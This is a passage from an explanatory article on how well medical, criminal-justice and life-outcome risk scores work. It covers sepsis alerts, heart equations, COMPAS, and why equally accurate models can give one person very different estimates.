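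Black women may have another reason for doubt, since medical research often includes too few of them. The title of the 1989 paper that introduced the Gail model refers to "white females who are being examined annually". Researchers have updated the model since then, but a patient can hardly tell from her result how well the model works for her.

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found a similar worry, which they call "uniqueness neglect", that AI takes less account of a patient's unique characteristics and circumstances than a human provider would. People were less willing to use health care from an AI and would pay less for it. Resistance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported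 a human's decision.

Describing care as personalised was enough to remove the resistance, so the worry seems to depend on perceived personalisation, as in the placebo-tailoring studies. But these experiments measured people's willingness to use an AI provider, not their belief in a percentage. In a 2020 reply to a commentary, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni and colleagues also explain that the resistance applies when all else is equal. People weigh it against other considerations, so they may still choose an AI with enough advantages.

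The idea that people reject numbers because something is missing has been tested fairly directly once. In another experiment, with 72 students, Dillard and co-workers led some of them to believe that the breast cancer calculator had used every factor they considered relevant. Bayne and colleagues report that this made no significant difference to the students' beliefs about their risk. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it raises the possibility that some people first feel that the number is wrong and then look for a missing factor.

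People can also have doubts before they get a score. For *Human-Precision Medicine Interaction*, Sun, Tenesa and Vines (2025) surveyed 254 people in the United Kingdom about polygenic risk scores, which combine the small effects of many genetic variants into an estimate of disease risk. Respondents were neutral overall and gave reliability the lowest rating. Among those who gave reasons for not wanting a score, 39% said that no doctor or other professional had recommended one. Others worried about privacy, or about coping with bad news they could not act on. One person thought that knowing about a high risk of Alzheimer's would be "like a ticking time bomb". Only 15 respondents had generated such a score, so the survey measured opinions of the idea rather than reactions to a personal result.

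### When patients accept the estimate

Newer studies have found both doubt and acceptance. In interviews published in 2025 as *Illness risk representations underlying women's breast cancer risk appraisals*, a woman with a family history of cancer was surprised to be placed in the lowest risk group. She said it was good news, but she didn't know "whether I'm convinced by it". In *How do women at increased risk of breast cancer make sense of their risk?*, Woof, McWilliams and colleagues found that some women doubted a higher rating, did not identify with the label "increased risk" and kept to their own view.

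Other results are more encouraging. In *A randomized study of 2 risk assessment models*, also from 2025, 47% of participants placed themselves in the same breast cancer risk group as the researchers' estimate before a personal assessment, and 65% did afterwards. These figures may be high partly because agreeing with a broad group is easier than agreeing with an exact percentage. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women's Decision-Making*, combined results for two online tools and found that they brought women's beliefs closer to their estimated risk.

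The clearest example of acceptance comes from a British clinic for women with a family history of breast cancer. *Are women's breast cancer risk appraisals in line with updated clinical risk estimates communicated?* found that patients' ratings of their own risk rose in line with the estimates they received. In *How do women experience a change in their clinically-derived breast cancer risk estimates*, women whose estimate had changed reacted positively and trusted the new one. Many had attended the clinic for years, and the researchers think this relationship helped. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned women to a familiar or unfamiliar clinic, and these patients may also have known more about breast cancer than most.

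Who delivers the result also seems to matter when an AI assesses the risk. AuntMinnie's *Many women interested in AI-based risk assessment for breast cancer* reports a survey in which 80.5% of women were comfortable with an AI assessing their risk, but they strongly preferred to hear the result from their own doctor. This fits Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance to AI disappeared when it supported a human decision.

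### Why people might accept an invented prediction but doubt a tested one

The results may conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. The investment experiment asked whether a prediction was convincing, and the kidney cancer experiment asked whether a number was believable. Most of the cancer and diabetes studies asked people to state their own risk and then compared it with the estimate. A woman could call 11% quite believable and still put her own risk at 20%. The breast cancer study that asked women for a direct comparison found more agreement than the studies that compared numbers, which supports this explanation. But those studies also differed in other ways, and none asked the same people both to rate an estimate's believability and to estimate their own risk.

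Words may also be harder to disagree with than numbers. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020) asked 141 cancer survivors to imagine choosing a chemotherapy treatment. Those who read only that a side effect was "common" put their own chance of getting it at 67% on average, compared with 34% among those who also read that it occurred in 10 out of 100 people.

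The second group seems to have rejected the number, since 34% is more than three times 10%. But about three-quarters of participants had experienced fatigue, one of the four side effects, so some had good reason to expect a higher risk than average. The first group had no number to reject, and people who expect a 10% or a 70% chance can all agree that a side effect is "common", much as Forer's students could all agree that they were self-critical. Ravi Grivois-Shah, a family doctor in Chicago, told American Medical News that patients find risk numbers confusing, and so describes risk only as high or low. This may avoid arguments, but patients can still imagine very different risks.

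Vromans and colleagues also varied whether the text referred to people in general or, for example, to "men like you" in the same age group. The risk was the same either way, but the tailored wording felt more personal, whether or not the text included numbers. It did not make people's estimates more accurate. In the version without numbers, it made the risk seem less uncertain and pushed estimates even higher. However, the effect of tailoring on estimates was less clear once the researchers accounted for people's number skills and past side effects.

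This experiment shows that words and numbers lead to different beliefs about risk, but not that people trust words more. Masson and colleagues found some evidence against that idea. People's confidence in their view of their own risk, rated on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.74 points after a pictograph and 0.48 after a bar chart, but by only 0.26 after a scale without numbers. None of these studies tested the same invented prediction both in words and as a percentage, so it is still a conjecture that wording explains the difference.

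People's reactions to the invented predictions may have depended on whether the news was welcome. This explanation is better tested because the researchers assigned flattering and unflattering versions at random. It works less well for medical scores. Most people in the cancer and diabetes studies had overestimated their risk, so the estimates should have been a relief, but many resisted them anyway. One possible reason is that a low score can have unwelcome consequences. At the family history clinic, some women whose estimate fell were no longer eligible for annual screening, and found this hard to accept. Another reason, though this is a guess, is that a low score may seem dangerous to believe, since a woman who wrongly thinks she is safe could miss a cancer.

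People's prior views of their own risk probably explain more. The woman who doubted her low score had long believed that her family history put her at risk, whereas few people can have a firm opinion about their chance of kidney cancer. The mood-meter studies in the previous section offer some support, since people who saw only the gauge judged it almost entirely by how closely it matched their own view. But the evidence on risk scores is mixed. In Masson and colleagues' trial, people who started out unsure of their risk became more confident after seeing an estimate, while people who were already sure did not. Yet straight after the estimate, only the people who had been sure got better at judging how their risk compared with other people's.

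Hardly anyone has a number in mind for how easily a stranger could identify them from a post. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about people who get an AI estimate of this risk. Participants mostly imagined that the characters would accept the estimate and act on it. This fits the idea that people are more open to numbers when they have no firm view. But the participants were imagining someone else's reaction, and Longoni and colleagues found that resistance to medical AI disappeared when the patient was someone else.

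Scherer is testing some of these explanations with women who receive real estimates, in a study the National Cancer Institute lists as active. She told Glasgow that some women may reject a number because it is threatening, others because it conflicts with what they expected, and others because the model was built from data on people unlike them. The results could help doctors respond to a patient's doubts, because someone who finds a number frightening needs a different conversation from someone who has noticed a real gap in the data.

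## How accurate risk scores are across groups of people

Researchers can test the model behind a risk score on thousands of new people, although a single patient can't test her own score. Some models do well in these tests, and others are barely more accurate than guessing. Accuracy often depends more on which outcome the model predicts and which people it is tested on than on how advanced the model is.

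### Heart scores in new populations

Heart risk scores are among the most thoroughly tested. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* tested them on more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, and found that they ranked patients by risk about as well as they had in their developers' own tests. Among the 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79, an older set of American equations ranked people as well as PREVENT did but substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group. PREVENT's estimates were much closer to the observed rates. As with QRISK2 and Framingham in the first section, the newer score improved the accuracy of the percentages more than the ranking.

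A smaller study, *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, did find that PREVENT ranked people by risk of cardiovascular death better than the older equations (AUC 0.77 versus 0.71), but only 55 of the 1,998 participants died of cardiovascular causes.

A risk score can be accurate on average but err in opposite directions for different groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups covers 424,277 White and 110,855 Asian patients. The equations ranked patients by risk about equally well in both groups, scoring 0.764 for White patients and 0.773 for Asian patients on a version of the AUC that accounts for the timing of events. But the calibration ratio, which is 1 when predicted and observed events match, was 0.84 for White patients, 1.18 for Asian patients overall, and 1.39 for Korean patients.

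The equations were less accurate for men in China. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* reports that PREVENT underestimated the ten-year risk of 63,845 men there by 29%, so a group of men with a true risk of 10% might get a predicted risk of about 7%. It underestimated the risk of 15,652 women by only 3%. A model made for China overestimated the women's risk by 48%, so a local model isn't necessarily more accurate.

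### One model for a thousand diseases

Most risk scores predict one disease or a few related ones, but Delphi-2M predicts more than 1,000. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues based it on the design of GPT-2, an early language model (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). Delphi-2M learns which diagnosis is likely to come next in a medical history, and how soon, much as a language model learns which word is likely to come next in a text.

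The researchers trained the model on 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large research cohort, and kept back another 100,639 for validation. They then applied it, unchanged, to registry data on 1.93 million people in Denmark. In the British validation group, the average AUC was 0.76. They calculated this among people of the same sex and similar age, so 0.5 would mean that the model predicts no better than age and sex alone. The AUC was above 0.5 for 97% of diagnoses, though only slightly for some. Predicted rates also closely matched observed ones within five-year age groups.

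The model was less accurate for diagnoses further in the future and for people in another country. Its average AUC was 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. In Denmark the average was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later British records. That is a small drop for a model used in a new country, especially as the Danish data did not include smoking, alcohol or weight.

The average also covers very different diseases. Delphi-2M's predictions for asthma and arthrosis (joint wear) stayed close to the usual rates for a person's age and sex, while its predictions for septicaemia (a dangerous blood infection) varied widely between people. The model roughly matched the usual clinical scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which is unsurprising because doctors also use that test to diagnose diabetes.

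The model's best result, an AUC of 0.97 for death, is less remarkable than it sounds because many of its next-event predictions follow a recent acute illness. In one participant's history, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. A doctor would also have expected a large increase.

Shmatko and colleagues also had the model simulate people's health after age 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% when using age and sex without medical history. Twenty years on, less than 14% were correct.

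Newer models show similarly small gains for some diseases. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), a large health model scored 0.826 for dementia, while age, sex and body mass index alone scored 0.802. The scores are close because age is such a strong predictor of dementia. For epilepsy, both did poorly, with the model at 0.628 and the three basic facts at 0.605.

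Results for cancer are more encouraging. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) tested MOTOR, a model that first learns general patterns from health records. MOTOR predicted breast, bowel, lung, pancreatic and liver cancer better three years ahead than an ordinary machine-learning model did one year ahead. The ordinary model used diagnoses, drugs, procedures and demographics, so it was harder to beat than a model using only age and sex.

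### A hospital score that fell short

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software keeps the records of many American hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published the first well-known independent test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model's AUC was 0.63. It flagged 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received prompt antibiotics and so would have benefited most from a warning.

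Results differed at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs for the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). A separate team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the second version without showing clinicians the scores (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

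| Version and place | Hospital visits | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| First version, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Second version, same four systems | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Second version, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 11% |

The last column allows only a rough comparison between studies because it depends on where each team set the cut-off. But the second version clearly beat the first on the same patients, and this time its AUCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The 2021 study isn't a reason to dismiss the current Epic model, because it tested a version that Epic has since replaced, though more than 100 health care organisations were still using that older version in August 2025.

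The new AUCs are high partly because they include easy cases. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department without being admitted, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to a ward from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A model can get a high AUC by separating the obviously well from the very ill, while being much less help with the patients doctors are unsure about.

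The score is not a percentage either. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A patient with a score of 30 would therefore count as high risk at Michigan but not at Emory.

### Why most flags for a rare event are wrong

Although the model has an AUC of 0.89, nearly nine in ten of the people it flags do not have sepsis, because sepsis is rare among people who come to a hospital. At Mass General Brigham, about 294 of every 10,000 visits involved sepsis. At the cut-off in the table, the model flagged 82.4% of these, or 242. It also flagged 19.3% of the other 9,706 visits, or 1,873. Of the 2,115 flagged visits, 242 involved sepsis, or 11.4%.

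In general, let *p* be the share of people who have the event, *s* the share of them whom the model flags, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags. The share of flags that are right is *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*). Keeping *s* and *f* the same and changing only how common the event is gives these results for 10,000 people:

| People who have the event | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
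|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,648 | 1,544 | 52% |
| 294 | 242 | 1,873 | 11% |
| 30 | 25 | 1,924 | 1.3% |

The model ranks people equally well in all three rows. The middle row is real and the other two are hypothetical, but many diseases a phone app might screen for are closer to the bottom row over a single year.

A flag can be useful even when most flagged patients don't have the condition. At Mass General Brigham, a patient's risk of sepsis was about 3% overall, about 11% with a flag, and about 0.7% without one. An 11% risk may well justify a nurse's visit, but it doesn't justify telling the patient that she has sepsis. Someone who reads "high risk" on her phone may not know whether the phrase is closer to "you should be checked" or "you have this condition."

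### Reoffending scores, lay people and simple rules

American courts use scores that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. One of the best known is COMPAS, a commercial system. In a 2018 online study, Dressel and Farid showed 400 people short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. People were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

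Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result. But they suspected the original design had helped the human participants, who learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges seldom find out so quickly, if at all. Nearly half of the defendants had also been rearrested, which makes predictions more accurate for people who tend to overestimate risk.

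Lin and colleagues therefore tried the same task with violent crime, for which police had rearrested only 11% of the defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without feedback 60%. A rule that always predicted no rearrest would have matched COMPAS and beaten both groups of people, even though the researchers had told them how rare rearrest was.

Ranking offenders by risk is a fairer test. In one comparison, participants and models had 15 facts about each offender. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of the offenders who later returned to prison, compared with 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half according to LSI-R, another widely used score, included 74%, and the riskiest half according to a standard regression model that the researchers fitted included 80%. People did about as well as the models when they had only a few facts,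 but worse when they had more.

Predicting rearrest doesn't require a complicated model. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) predicted it in the COMPAS data from only age and the number of earlier adult offences, because models with few inputs had already done well on these data. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, which uses a national database of offenders, also found criminal history, age and gender among the strongest predictors.

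Recent reviews find these scores modestly accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six scores that courts use before trial, and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of sentencing scores. Very few studies report calibration, so a judge often has no good evidence that a predicted risk of 40% means the outcome occurs in 40 of 100 cases. It is also unclear whether judges predict better or worse than the scores. One simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while another study found that a pretrial score made more mistakes than judges did on their own.

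### Predicting how a child's life will go

Life outcomes such as school grades have proved even harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used survey data on American families from a child's birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple four-variable model.

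The teams' scores are *R*² values. An *R*² of 0 means a model does no better than predicting the average for everybody, and 1 means perfect prediction. According to *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), the best scores were about 0.23 for material hardship, such as trouble paying bills, and 0.19 for school grades. The best scores for the other four outcomes were lower.

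Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, with up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median *R*² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single input was 0.01. For 31% of outcomes, the selected models did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

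Some outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). For height, a model with only two inputs, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, matched the complex models' score of 0.62.

These numbers can exaggerate how much less accurate predictions of life outcomes are than predictions of heart disease, because *R*² tends to be low for rare yes-or-no events. By a rough calculation, a well-calibrated heart score with an AUC of 0.77 would have an *R*² below 0.1 if 5% of people had the event. In the 2026 results, the small improvement from the thousands of extra models is more discouraging than the 0.03 itself.

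Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for one boy, Charles, who got 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games, which no survey at age nine could have recorded. His mother put a stop to this, and his grades recovered.

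Lundberg and colleagues call this irreducible error, because no algorithm can remove it without different information. They distinguish it from learning error, which occurs when a model has too few examples to find the right pattern. The Challenge offered 12,942 pieces of information per family but only 2,121 families to learn from, so its predictions probably contained both kinds of error.

Data on more people may not solve the problem. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reached its conclusion using both a detailed survey and records on a whole population. Cantrell and colleagues cite work by Sivak and co-workers in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger registry, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Newer methods might do better. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and did not test recent models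 that learn from many different tables of data before seeing the data in question.

### Why accuracy drops between development and use

Epic's first sepsis model shows how a developer can report a good result in good faith. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Hospitals bill differently, so a billing code is only a proxy for the outcome that matters. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one patients or hospitals care about.

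Even the newer version's measured accuracy depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores, and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Reoffending scores have a similar problem because researchers usually measure reoffending by arrests or convictions. Many crimes never lead to either, and the number that do depends partly on how much policing an area gets. Courts also can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

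Timing caused a second problem for Epic's sepsis model. Its developers had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering laboratory tests, and the model used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score. If the patient's records later confirm the diagnosis, the score looks like a successful prediction in old data, but on the ward it would reflect what the doctor already suspected.

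Researchers can test for this by discarding every score that comes after doctors first show signs of suspecting sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Removing scores from after the first antibiotic order caused no such drop. In the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, accounting for all the main signs of suspicion lowered the AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the second version seems to give some real warning.

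A model can also lose accuracy because it is used on different people. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

*Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* proposes one possible reason why PREVENT underestimates heart risk in Black patients, veterans and people who are poor or uninsured. The equations allow for the chance that a person will die of something else first, but they treat all other deaths as one category. In the population that supplied the original data, cancer was the most common of these other causes. The paper argues that this adjustment makes the heart risk estimate too low in populations where overdoses, suicides and injuries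 cause more deaths.

Delphi-2M learned a pattern that comes partly from record-keeping. UK Biobank has hospital records for some participants but not others, and the model predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate in people with any other hospital record as in people with none. Some people with such records are sicker, but others may only have more complete files. In a health system that keeps records differently, this pattern could make the model's predictions less accurate.

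Finally, using a score can change the clinical practice it was trained on. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. The alert would then look correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four health systems had already used the first version, so the comparison can't show what happens when a hospital first starts using alerts.

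### What a user would need to know

A person who gets a risk score first needs to know which event it predicts, over what period, and whether anyone has tested it on people like her. She also needs calibration results, preferably stated as something like "of 100 people with this result, 11 had the disease". If she has to fill out a long questionnaire to get the score, it would help to know how much better the score predicts the event than her age and sex alone. She should also know who tested the score and which version they used, as the two Epic models show.

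The makers of QRISK3 and PREVENT have made their equations available for outsiders to test. Commercial developers are often less open. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the company behind COMPAS provides only limited documentation of how the tool works. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed its second sepsis model, but those customers are health systems, not patients. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

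These products are sold to courts and hospitals, which can employ statisticians and demand evidence before they buy. None of the studies described here covers how many consumer phone apps publish comparable tests of their risk scores.

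## Why a score can be accurate for a group and uncertain for one person

Tests on thousands of patients can show that a score is well calibrated, but not that one patient's number is the only correct one for her. A second model may do just as well in the same tests and give her a very different number. One reason is that her number depends on which people count as similar to her, which is the reference class problem from the first section.

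### One woman and three correct percentages

Suppose Maria is 58, smokes and goes running every week. Researchers have followed 10,000 women of her age for ten years and recorded who had a heart attack or stroke, with these invented results:

| | Women | Had an event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and run | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Smoke, don't run | 1,800 | 376 | 21% |
| Run, don't smoke | 1,800 | 76 | 4% |
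| Neither | 6,200 | 524 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

A calculator that uses only age gives Maria a 10% risk. A calculator that uses age and smoking gives her 20%, because 400 of the 2,000 smokers had an event. A calculator that uses age and running gives her 5%, because 100 of the 2,000 runners had one. All three percentages are correct frequencies, and all three calculators are perfectly calibrated for these women. The percentages would still differ even if researchers followed another million women.

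Asking about both smoking and running gives Maria a risk of 12%, but that figure comes from only 200 women, so the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 17%. We could also ask about her family history, job and diet. Each further question makes the group more like her but also smaller. Eventually she would be the only person in it, and we would have no outcomes from which to calculate a rate, because her ten years haven't happened yet.

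The calculator that includes smoking has an AUC of 0.61 in this table, compared with 0.5 for age alone, so it is the better choice for a clinic. For Maria, though, the age-only estimate of 10% is closer to her risk of 12% than the smoking calculator's 20%. A model that ranks a population better can still give less accurate estimates for some people in it.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers whether the percentages might settle as we add more facts about a person, and approach a "deep" risk that belongs to that person alone. There is little evidence that they would, and more would be hard to collect because we would run out of people who share all the same facts. Too many facts might also turn every risk into 0% or 100%. Someone who knew the exact motion of the thumb, the coin and the air might be able to predict a coin toss, but that isn't what people mean by the chance of heads.

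We can't determine individual risks from group results. As *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) explains, a group's risk is the average of its members' risks. In a group of 200 women who smoke and run, each might have a risk of 12%, or half might have a risk of 4% and the other half 20%. We would expect 24 events in both cases.

### Chance, and doubt about the model

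Even if everyone agreed on 12% for Maria, nobody could tell her whether she would be one of the 12 in every 100 who have an event. Barreñada and colleagues call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning the chance that remains when two people match on every predictor. What counts as chance depends on which predictors are used. The survey did not contain enough information to predict the falling grades of the teenager in the previous section, who was playing video games in the basement, but his mother could probably have predicted them.

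Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether 12% is the right number in the first place. Barreñada and colleagues divide it by its source:

| Source of doubt | Example | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A different 10,000 women would have given slightly different weights | Yes |
| Modelling choices | One team uses regression and another uses machine learning | Not much |
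| Measurement | One hospital records a tumour's diameter and another its volume | Not much |
| Population | Half of the tumours are cancerous in one hospital and a quarter in another | Not much |

The ranges sometimes given with a risk estimate, such as 95% confidence intervals, normally cover only the uncertainty from sampling. To estimate uncertainty from other sources, researchers have to build many models and compare their predictions for the same people.

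### 59,400 models for 100 patients

Barreñada and colleagues did this for women with a suspicious ovarian tumour. A model estimates the chance that the tumour is cancerous, which helps a doctor decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist cancer surgeon. The researchers used records of 1,122 patients who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set aside 100 as a test group.

Their preferred model was a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It had six predictors: age, the tumour's size, how much of it was solid, a blood marker called CA125, whether there were tumours on both ovaries, and whether small growths in the tumour had a blood supply. They then varied the modelling approach (33 options), the way they handled the measurements and missing blood results (six options), and the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Malmö or Rome). This gave 594 scenarios.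 For each scenario, they trained 100 models, each on a different random sample, so each of the 100 patients got an estimate from 59,400 models.

The researchers measured the disagreement about each patient as the range of her estimates after dropping the highest and lowest 2.5%. They also counted how many models' estimates fell on the minority side of a 10% cut-off for recommending surgery. The table gives averages over the 100 patients.

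| Patients in each training sample | Range, only the sample varied | Range, everything varied | Minority decisions, only the sample varied | Minority decisions, everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training cases, a conventional analysis would suggest that a typical patient's estimate was reliable to within a few points, but estimates from the full set of models differed by 39 points (0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1). For one patient, the estimates covered almost the whole scale. The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, so it did not reflect these differences.

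The 11% is also an average. For a patient whose tumour is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous, nearly all the models give the same recommendation, but for some patients the recommendations split almost evenly.

### Were all those models reasonable?

Some models split age and tumour size at the median, so a woman just over the median age counted the same as a woman of 88. Some used decision trees without tuning them. One method of filling in missing CA125 results used the patient's diagnosis, which a doctor making a prediction doesn't have yet. Some of the models would have done more harm than good compared with operating on everyone or no one.

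The share of tumours that were cancerous also differed between hospitals, from about 23% in the Malmö data to 37% in Leuven and about half in Rome. A careful team would adjust a model from Rome before using it in Leuven, and Barreñada and colleagues recommend updating models locally.

The researchers varied one source at a time around the preferred model, using 10,000 training cases. The average range was 4 points for the sample, 9 for measurement and missing data, 11 for the hospital and 18 for modelling choices, or 11 for modelling choices when only regression models were included. These ranges are not strictly comparable because they come from different numbers of models (only three for the hospitals). But they suggest that if a patient chose among competently built regression models for her own hospital, her scores would differ by closer to 11 points than 39.

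Barreñada and colleagues defend the wider set by arguing that researchers often use these discouraged methods in published models. That makes 39 points a fair picture of what a patient might meet in practice, but not of the best that modelling can do. They also argue that they probably underestimated the full uncertainty because they never swapped the six predictors for others. Some of their models dropped weak predictors automatically, but none added a new one, so the study mostly leaves out the problem that gave Maria three percentages. However, cancer was common among these patients, and the ranges would be narrower for a rare event.

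The training data were synthetic. A program used the real records from each hospital to generate 100,000 artificial patients with similar characteristics. Such data can show how a model becomes more stable as it is trained on more cases of the same kind, but not what 10,000 real patients would add. The researchers repeated the exercise with samples of 400 real patients, and the average range was again 46 points. They didn't have enough real patients to check the larger samples.

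### Established models disagree too

Models that doctors use can also give the same patient very different risk estimates. Stern (2010) reviews several comparisons in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*. In the clearest one, Lemeshow and co-workers applied two models of the risk of death to 11,320 intensive-care patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But the two estimates were 10 to 20 points apart for 19.1% of patients and more than 20 points apart for another 19.8%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other used 13, but they had only three in common.

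In another comparison, two breast cancer calculators gave only moderately correlated results (*r* = 0.55) for 491 women with a family history of the disease. The researchers suggested that it might be best to tell women both numbers. Stern admits that the models in his review were not all equally accurate, so some disagreements may have arisen only because one model was worse.

He also uses six imaginary patients to show why equally good models can disagree. Three of the six will have the event. Each model puts three patients in a high-risk group, two of whom will have the event, and three in a low-risk group, one of whom will. There are three ways to choose the two patients with the event for the high-risk group and three ways to choose the one without it, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 such models. All nine have the same calibration and AUC (0.67), yet every patient is in the high-risk group under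 some models and the low-risk group under others. A patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group under only six of the nine.

Stern concludes that "risk is in the eye of the beholder" and quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who called it "total nonsense" to name any particular value as an individual's risk. The example proves only the weaker claim that two models with the same test results can disagree, not that they usually do.

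A study of British heart scores shows how much the choice of predictors can change a person's estimate. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) started with a model that used the same predictors as QRISK2 and added more in stages, including alcohol abuse, anxiety, region and calendar year. The first model gave some people a risk of 9% to 10%, just below the cut-off for statins. For 95% of the women in this group, the fullest model's estimates were between 4.4% and 16.3%, and the range for men was almost the same. A measure similar to the AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.87 for all the models.

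The largest cause of the disagreement was the calendar year. Heart disease and strokes were becoming about 4% less common each year, or about a third less common over ten years. A model that ignores this trend will overestimate risk for today's patients, so this part of the disagreement is an error researchers can correct rather than a case of two equally good answers. The fullest version also filled in missing measurements differently, which added some variation.

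### Changing only the method, or only the random start

A person's estimated risk can vary with the modelling method, even when the data and predictors stay the same. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used five methods to predict which of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms had a blood clot in a deep vein. The models had similar AUCs, between 0.81 and 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk was 0% with a random forest, 1.1% with ordinary logistic regression, 1.2% with a neural network, 2.8% with a modified regression and 10% with a support vector machine. At the usual 2% cut-off, two of the five models would have flagged this patient.

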